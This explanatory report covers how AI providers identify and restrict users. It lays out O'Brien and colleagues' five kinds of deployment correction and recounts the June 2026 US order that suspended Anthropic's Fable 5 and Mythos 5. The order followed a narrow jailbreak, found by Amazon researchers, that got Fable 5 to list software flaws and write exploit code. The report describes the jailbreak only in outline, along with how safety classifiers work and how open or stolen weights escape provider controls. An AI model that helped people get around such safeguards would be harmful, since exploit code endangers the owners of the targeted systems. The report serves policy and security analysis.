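# Why AI providers struggle to tell legitimate users from malicious ones, and what that means for withdrawing a dangerous capability

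## What a provider knows about its users, and how it can limit them

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives others access to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, are two of the best known. Customers send the model a request, usually text or code, and the model returns an answer. Providers forbid harmful uses in their terms of service and use software and human reviewers to catch customers who break those terms.

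Enforcement is hardest for dual-use capabilities, which serve both defenders and attackers. The standard example is finding software flaws, which a programmer can repair and an intruder can exploit. To help only the programmer, a provider has to tell the two apart, but it often knows little about either. If the capability proves dangerous, the provider may have to block it for everyone or leave it open to everyone. How selectively it can restrict access depends on what it knows about its users, which in turn depends on how their requests reach it.

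### How a request reaches the model

When a person signs up for a chatbot in their own name, the account holder (the party registered with the provider) and the end user (the person or program that sends the request) are usually the same. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, listed what the company collects about such a person: name, email address, phone number, payment details if they pay, device and browser type, times of use, and the text of prompts and answers. The company also records the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and estimates a location from it. Much of this is only what the person chose to type in. Anyone can open a new email account, and a commercial relay service can make a connection appear to come from another country.

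Since July 2026, Anthropic's terms have also provided for age and identity checks. A spokesperson said the checks concern a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company has flagged for possible violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts. Business plans and the developer platform fall under other agreements.

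When an employer buys access for its staff, the provider's contract is with the employer. The requests still run through the model, but the employer decides who gets an account and knows what each person's job is. Anthropic's 2024 policy did not cover people who use Claude through an employer's account, and referred them to the employer's own policy. Employers also decide who within their own organisation gets restricted capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the company approves an organisation for a special programme, and the organisation then assigns access to groups of its own people.

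When someone uses a model through an app, another company may stand between them and the provider. Suppose a software firm sells a coding assistant that passes its users' requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The provider knows the firm, bills it and receives the text of the requests, but the network address it sees is normally that of the firm's servers. The firm's users may have no account with the provider.

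Providers have a partial remedy for this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that apps attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This label stays the same for each user. The app makes it by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that the provider cannot read the original. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a similar optional field and tells developers to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it. Some apps reach the model through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that passes along the label but nothing that identifies the person.

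Such a label lets a provider see that forty suspicious requests came from one user, without learning who that user is. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious traffic from an app that sends no labels can lead to a temporary loss of access for the app's whole organisation, while an app that sends them may have only the one user blocked. But the label is only as reliable as the app's sign-up process. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns app makers that a block works only if they stop the blocked person from opening a new account. It advises them to require a log-in and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. App makers largely decide for themselves whether to take these steps.

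Anthropic has started to collect information about the customers of platforms that use Claude. Its *Create User Profile* describes a system in which a platform registers its end customers with Anthropic and sends the matching ID with their requests. An end customer may be an individual user of the platform's product or a company to which the platform resells Claude. The platform can also generate an Anthropic link that sends a customer to a verification portal. But the customer's real-world name is an optional field.

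When a provider sells through a cloud reseller, it may not see the text either. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that until June 2026, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS and the models' makers never saw them. To use Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Anthropic wanted the data to catch new kinds of attack that its automatic filters missed. Customers objected, and one German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the condition a "deal breaker". Hospitals and other regulated businesses had chosen Bedrock because their data did not leave it.

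That arrangement no longer applies. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS itself keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, may review them, and does not pass them to the model provider. Some large customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. AWS also enforces the rules. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it runs the automated detection, sends questions to the email address on the account, and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or fails to reply. The company that built the model, and presumably knows its dangers best, therefore does not receive the stored traffic. AWS holds it, and AWS's customer may itself be an app with thousands of users.

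### Identity, attribute, authorisation and intent

Suppose a provider receives a few thousand lines of code with the request "find the flaws in this code". The sender might be the code's owner, who wants to repair it. It might be a tester the owner hired to attack the program before someone else does. Or it might be a thief who copied the code from the owner's server and is looking for a way back in. All three can send the same words, and the same answer would be useful to each of them.

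Identity is the easiest thing to check. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows a photo ID. Banks make similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Identity checks make it harder for someone the provider has banned to come back, and they give the police a name to start from. But the owner, the tester and the thief may all hold valid passports, so a provider that checked only identity would let all three through.

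An attribute is a fact about the user that holds whatever the task, such as age, nationality or employer. The right documents can establish many of these. A passport shows nationality, but a driving licence usually does not, and an IP address gives at best a location, which doesn't reveal the citizenship of a foreigner living in the United States. This distinction mattered in June 2026, when a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and the company switched both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the customers of AI companies that controlling log-ins might not be enough. Staff can also reach a model through an internal tool, an API call or an autonomous agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own. An agent has no nationality, so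 somebody has to establish which people it is working for. Nationality doesn't help in the case of the stolen code, because the thief and the owner may have the same one.

Authorisation means permission from someone entitled to give it. Owners of code can authorise themselves. A hired tester usually has a contract that names the systems to test and the dates, while a thief has no permission. A provider could in principle ask to see the contract, but it would prove less than a passport does, because the provider would still need to know whether the person who signed it owns the code and whether the code in the request belongs to the system named in the contract. A tester who has permission to attack one client's program on Monday may have none for the program they open on Tuesday, so the provider would have to check every task, whereas an identity check can cover a customer for months.

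No provider discussed here does that. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers wider access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants supply details of the organisation and themselves, describe their security work, and attest to certain security controls. This establishes their line of work, but not that they have permission for a particular job. OpenAI states that approval under its own programme for security users governs access to the model, not the scope of an engagement, and it tells developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the action runs. Anthropic's terms for ordinary consumers make users themselves responsible for having the rights or authority over what they submit, according to the copy of the July 2026 policy on the website ConductAtlas.

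No document can prove what a user intends to do with an answer. A provider can only infer it from what else the account has asked for, how fast, and against what targets. OpenAI monitors traffic to its cybersecurity models for these signs and may limit access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. It acknowledges that it will occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work, because testing a system's defences looks much like breaking them. Permission to test a system doesn't guarantee good intent either, since a hired tester with a valid passport and contract could report some flaws to the client and sell others.

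### Five ways to limit a model already in use

Testing before release does not find every danger, and users keep discovering new ways to extend what a model can do. *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, then researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore sets out what a provider can do once customers are using a model. It sorts the measures into five kinds. The paper notes that a ban on high-stakes uses requires know-your-customer procedures; the other entries in the right-hand column below follow from how each measure works.

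| Kind of correction | Examples | What the provider must know about users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking certain people or groups; keeping an allowlist, a list of approved users | Who they are, or at least which requests are theirs |
| Limits on frequency of use | A cap on prompts per hour, on end users or on the number of apps | Nothing for a general cap; which requests are whose for a cap per user |
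| Limits on capabilities | Filtering answers; shortening the text the model can take in at once; stopping customers from retraining it; training an ability out | Nothing |
| Limits on use cases | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting the model off from web browsing and other tools | What the customer uses the model for, if the provider bans a use; nothing if it removes a tool |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market; powering it off; destroying it | Nothing |

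Measures that require no knowledge of users affect all of them. If a provider filters out every answer that describes a software flaw, it stops the thief, but also the owner and the tester. A cap on prompts per hour slows a criminal who is scanning a thousand programs, but does little against one who is examining a single program. Only limits on particular users could, in principle, stop the thief and spare the other two, and for that the provider must be able to tell them apart. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 that paying customers are fairly easy to identify and group, but that users of downstream applications may be harder to identify, so reaching them would take know-your-customer rules and agreements to share data. The hashed labels and user profiles that providers now offer are early and mostly voluntary steps in that direction.

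With an allowlist, a provider keeps serving some customers it knows well and cuts off the rest, so it does not need to identify the attackers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this when attackers are numerous or unknown. In one of their examples, a provider finds evidence that someone is using its model to design a new pathogen. It keeps the model running for a short list of customers whose work is critical to safety and moves everyone else back to an older model until it has fixed the problem. The provider can only do this quickly if it has drawn up the list beforehand.

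A company that has approved an account still does not know who is using it. In another of their scenarios, a company whose filters are failing considers keeping its approved customers online but decides against it, because the attackers are skilled enough to break into those customers' accounts and carry on from there.

Shutting down a model avoids all these questions, but O'Brien and colleagues expected it to break the applications that customers had built on the model, possibly causing deaths in some industries, and to drive customers to competitors. They advised providers to include the right to restrict a model in their contracts and to require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback ready. They also wanted any partner that holds a copy of the model to be bound by the provider's decision. This matters when a reseller offers the model. To take its two models off Bedrock in June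 2026, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access.

### Why none of this works once the weights are public

All five kinds of correction work only if someone who answers to the provider controls the computers that run the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model without the provider. Some developers publish their weights, and others may have theirs stolen.

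Once someone else is running a copy of the model, the provider has no account to close and cannot limit prompts per hour. A filter is usually a separate program, which the new operator can leave out. Where the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, further training can often undo the refusals. If a dangerous ability comes to light a year after release, the developer can shut down its own servers but cannot recall the copies running elsewhere. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. They warned that theft of the weights removes control in the same way.

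They saw one remaining point of control. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of specialised chips, most of which are in cloud companies' data centres. These companies could check the identity of new customers who rent, for instance, more than 1,000 chips for three months, and governments could ask them to cut off a harmful operation. That might catch someone running a large criminal service, but it would probably miss a thief who has one stolen program and needs only a few rented machines for a weekend.

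## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. It could still withdraw the models because it had not published their weights, and both ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

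### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that read requests and answers) to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US and British governments and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible.

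Researchers at Amazon soon found one. Amazon is among Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models through Bedrock. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon, and other accounts differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also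 called senior officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning.

On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models off the market. The two sides were still arguing when the Commerce Department's written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

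In the most precise account, from Axios, the 90-minute deadline often mentioned in news reports was set in a phone call before the directive. Axios's source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not describe. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the directive arrived. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed about four and a half hours to carry it out.

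Most reports trace the figure for the deadline to Anthropic's side. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's reporting, attributes it to a company spokesperson. Anthropic did not mention it in either of its posts about the order. Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Both accounts could be true, since a short deadline may well have followed hours of failed persuasion.

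### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had prompted the model in a way that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown had made the finding sound less serious. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, called the flaws minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code.

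Such a request could come from a programmer doing routine work or from a thief with a stolen copy of the code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report that Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

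Moussouris and Sacks may have been describing the same output. Code that demonstrates an exploit lets a defender confirm that a flaw is real, but it also gives an attacker a starting point. How much it helps an attacker depends on what other tools can already do, and Anthropic said that weaker models could produce the same results. Most of the public detail about the report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the finding, while Sacks was defending a decision the administration had already made.

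### What the order required

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, the letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

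Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

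Anthropic needed a licence to serve the models abroad or to a foreign person inside the United States. The second requirement came from a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* concludes that to keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them.

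Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal term "foreign person" excludes citizens and lawful residents of the United States but includes companies and other bodies incorporated elsewhere. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa would need a licence, while a Canadian colleague with permanent residence would not, so a check on nationality alone would not have distinguished them.

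The order also applied to Anthropic's staff. The company at least knew who they were, but many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them could exclude some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With a few weeks to comply, it could have asked people for passports and visas, but on the evening of June 12 it had only the information it had already collected.

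Blocking by country would have satisfied only part of the order. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, and it could have refused every connection from outside the United States. But foreigners inside the country would still have had access, and the order covered them too.

Billing records have a similar weakness. A payment card comes with a billing address and the name of the bank that issued it. Foreigners living in the United States commonly have American bank accounts, and some Americans abroad have foreign ones. Parents and employers also pay for other people's subscriptions.

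With a company account, the employer often has the missing information. American employers must check that each new employee may work in the country, and the form they use separates citizens and permanent residents from other foreigners. Anthropic had no access to those forms, so it would have had to ask each business customer to sort its staff and contractors into those two groups and vouch for the result within hours. A customer incorporated abroad would have needed a licence even if all its staff were American.

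Requests made through another company's software were harder still, because Anthropic often does not know who the app's users are. Even those companies could not have quickly established who was using the models. Greenberg Traurig advised them to search internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for anything that might call the two models, including software that switches to the newest model automatically. Some firms may not have known that they were using Fable 5. A single request can also contain the work of many people, as when a program reviews overnight everything that a team of programmers wrote during the day.

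Anthropic was introducing identity checks at the time, and some users suspected that they were meant to enforce the order. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* traced the checks to earlier decisions. Anthropic had announced in April that the verification firm Persona would run them. It published the matching change to its privacy policy on June 8, a day before Fable 5 came out, to take effect on July 8. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the change was unrelated to the two models.

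The checks would also have been wrong in many cases. Anthropic accepted driving licences, which foreigners on visas can also get. Many Americans have no passport, and a foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident. Each check normally takes less than five minutes, but Anthropic said the recall affected hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic could have switched the models off for everyone and then readmitted people as they proved their status, which would have shortened the shutdown for some Americans. But to avoid a shutdown, the company would have needed a list of verified users before the letter came.

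### Nationality as a stand-in for intent

The government was worried about what people might do with the models. One of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter concerns the risk that a technology will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. No company could have recorded its users' malice, and no document can rule out such plans, so the order used nationality instead. Anthropic could have recorded its users' nationality but had not.

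If Anthropic had verified every user's passport and visa, it could have obeyed the order exactly and kept serving Americans. But the Amazon technique would still have worked just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service could have hired an American or broken into an American's account. A British bank, however, would have lost a tool for finding flaws in its own systems. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

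The government soon stopped relying on nationality. When Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, he exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement. Whether a foreign engineer could use the model now depended on whether officials had approved their employer.

Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that officials used export controls, but "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". If he is right, it did not matter that nationality is a poor guide to intent, because officials expected or wanted Anthropic to shut the models down altogether.

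Swire did not claim inside knowledge, but the sequence of events supports this reading. Officials first asked Anthropic to fix the models or remove them from the market, which would have affected Americans as much as anyone. They turned to export controls only when that failed. The president's June 2 executive order on AI had set up a voluntary process for new models, so it gave officials no obvious way to force a recall.

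Some evidence suggests that foreign access was a concern in its own right. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak. A suspicion about China would better explain an order limited to Chinese users, but this order also covered Canadians.

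### The dispute over motive and process

According to the administration, a trusted partner of both sides reported a serious flaw and Anthropic would not act. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that this was a bad decision. Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order issued ten days earlier, and a source familiar with the officials' thinking said Anthropic had at first responded that the problem was not real.

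Anthropic said it had told the government several times about the planned release and had received explicit approval. It said officials then gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not specify the danger. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

The two accounts agree that Anthropic argued the finding was minor and kept the models running through Friday afternoon, but they differ on whether that amounted to a refusal. Anthropic's later classifier shows that the company could block the technique, though probably not in 90 minutes. It could have paused the models while it worked on a fix, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that doing so would have prevented the order. Anthropic saw a pause as recalling a product over a fault that it expected every AI model to share.

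Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to give an earlier version of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report reached officials who were already considering them.

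Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation for a contract dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved that decision right. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the motive was punishment or an extreme view of national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security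 researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

The government's evidence remained unclear after the models returned. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, which the law does not require for this kind of notice.

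Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to issue the order. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but never the model itself. Mayer Brown notes that three published opinions from the export bureau, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as something other than an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible on its face, partly because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

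Anthropic does not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. At the July hearing, Kessler defended the existing arrangement, in which companies choose whether to share their models with the government before release. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model if they did not share it.

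## What the shutdown cost, and what risk it removed

Fable 5 was offline for about eighteen days. The American organisations that got Mythos 5 back first went two weeks without it. Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on what users lost and how much it hindered attackers, who still had other models.

### What users and security teams lost

For ordinary users the shutdown was mostly an inconvenience. In a notice that 9to5Mac reproduced, Anthropic told them that open Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and that new sessions would run on their default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable. Programs that called Fable 5 through the API would get errors until their developers switched them to another Claude model. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had to stop a software project because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it than Fable 5, which had been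 making solid progress. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* pointed out that companies that had built products around the two models had no date for their return, and Anthropic could not give them one.

Security teams with access to Mythos lost more. Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now runs a security consultancy, said many of these teams were using the model to find vulnerabilities and try out new defences before attackers learned to make full use of such tools. She said the time for doing so was already running out. That August,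 OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also described the time for strengthening defences as limited. If they are right, losing two weeks in June 2026 did more harm than losing two weeks later would have.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser gives an idea of what defenders stood to lose. A browser runs code from every site its user visits, so a single flaw can expose many people. Scientific American reported that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla may have searched different code or spent more computing time on the second round, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a team that had to go back to an Opus model might miss many vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tried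 Mythos on live code from critical parts of its network. The model combined minor bugs into more serious attacks and wrote code to check whether they would work.

Mozilla had already fixed its 271 flaws, so the order did not undo that work. It temporarily stopped other organisations from doing the same kind of work, and the number of flaws they would have found in that time is unknown.

### The open letter

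On June 14 a group of security professionals wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security startup Corridor, organised the letter. It had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reported that the signatories included people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They argued that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good", so the order took the best tools away from defenders and did little to hold attackers back. They also asked the government to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process in future.

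Moussouris had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, but she acknowledged in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the colleagues who signed with her had not. Their signatures show how much the profession values these models but add no independent evidence about the jailbreak. Stamos later reviewed an analysis of the research and found only risks that other public models also present, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

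There is some tension in the letter's argument, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers could. Stamos addressed this in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). He said that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and is especially strong at writing working exploits, and that Fable looked promising for other defensive jobs, such as detecting intrusions automatically. But he said many models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do. On this account, the shutdown removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere, along with others that defenders would find hard to replace. Defenders may also find it harder to switch. A criminal can change models in an afternoon, but a bank's security team may need approval before it sends the bank's code to a new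 provider, particularly a Chinese one.

Stamos also worried about what providers would learn from the order. He told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". If a provider expects punishment whenever its model finds a vulnerability, it may remove abilities that defenders already use. Moussouris had predicted that any fix for the Amazon technique would make Fable worse for defence, and she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it had. Anthropic itself said that its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and this continued after the order ended.

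### What allied countries lost

The suddenness of the shutdown alarmed other governments at least as much as the loss of the models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) stressed that access had ended without notice and urged European states to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the European Commission was assessing the consequences for EU users. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so any pilot of it can hardly have got past setup.

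Fortune (2026) called large European firms collateral damage in a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. Théodore Christakis (2026), who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, likewise rejected the idea that Washington had deliberately used a "kill switch" against its allies. American customers lost the models at the same moment.

Britain's big banks had no access to Mythos before the order, so the order at most prolonged their wait, though they are sometimes counted among the losers. Two weeks before the order, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said British banks were still waiting for access, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. In July the largest lenders still had no date for getting it, and the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American ones, Reuters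 reported. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the administration refused, according to press reports collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Mowshowitz also noted that the order could shut out the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards.

Weaker defences abroad can hurt the United States too. Swire told Scientific American that American security depends on the security of foreign counterparties, and that the failure of a major European bank would do damage in the United States. An intruder can also break into a poorly protected foreign partner and move from there into an American company's network.

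The loss of trust may last longer than the shutdown did. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compared the episode with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama later added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust remained, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Some 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 AI projects of their own. Many of these must have begun before June, so the order probably reinforced an existing trend. The British defence think tank RUSI similarly concluded in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that allied users now know they can lose a leading model overnight.

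Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called the restriction a "very blunt instrument" and feared that it would drive customers from American companies to Chinese ones. He added that an outright ban can mean losing control of a technology, because people find ways around the ban. Stamos said that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American providers and setting up open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If many did so, the order moved some use of AI to models that neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch off.

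### How much risk the shutdown removed

Withdrawing a model removes only the risk that its substitutes don't also pose. Suppose Fable 5 would find five flaws in the thief's stolen code. If GPT-5.5 finds the same five, switching off Fable 5 prevents nothing. If GPT-5.5 finds only three of them, the shutdown keeps the other two from the thief, at least until a better model comes along. If a substitute takes more skill or money to use, or carries a higher risk of getting caught, the withdrawal also stops some attackers and slows others. The risk removed therefore depends on how the withdrawn model compares with the best tool an attacker can still get and knows how to use.

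Anthropic made part of this comparison after the order by giving other models the tasks from the Amazon report. It published the results on June 30.

| What Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report | Models that did the same in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of software vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Wrote code showing how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 |

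Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so an order to an American provider would not have affected it. According to Stamos, GPT-5.5 had no separate classifier to stop such requests. Four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2 with weights that anyone could download. Stamos put it only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks, though nobody had yet measured its hacking ability.

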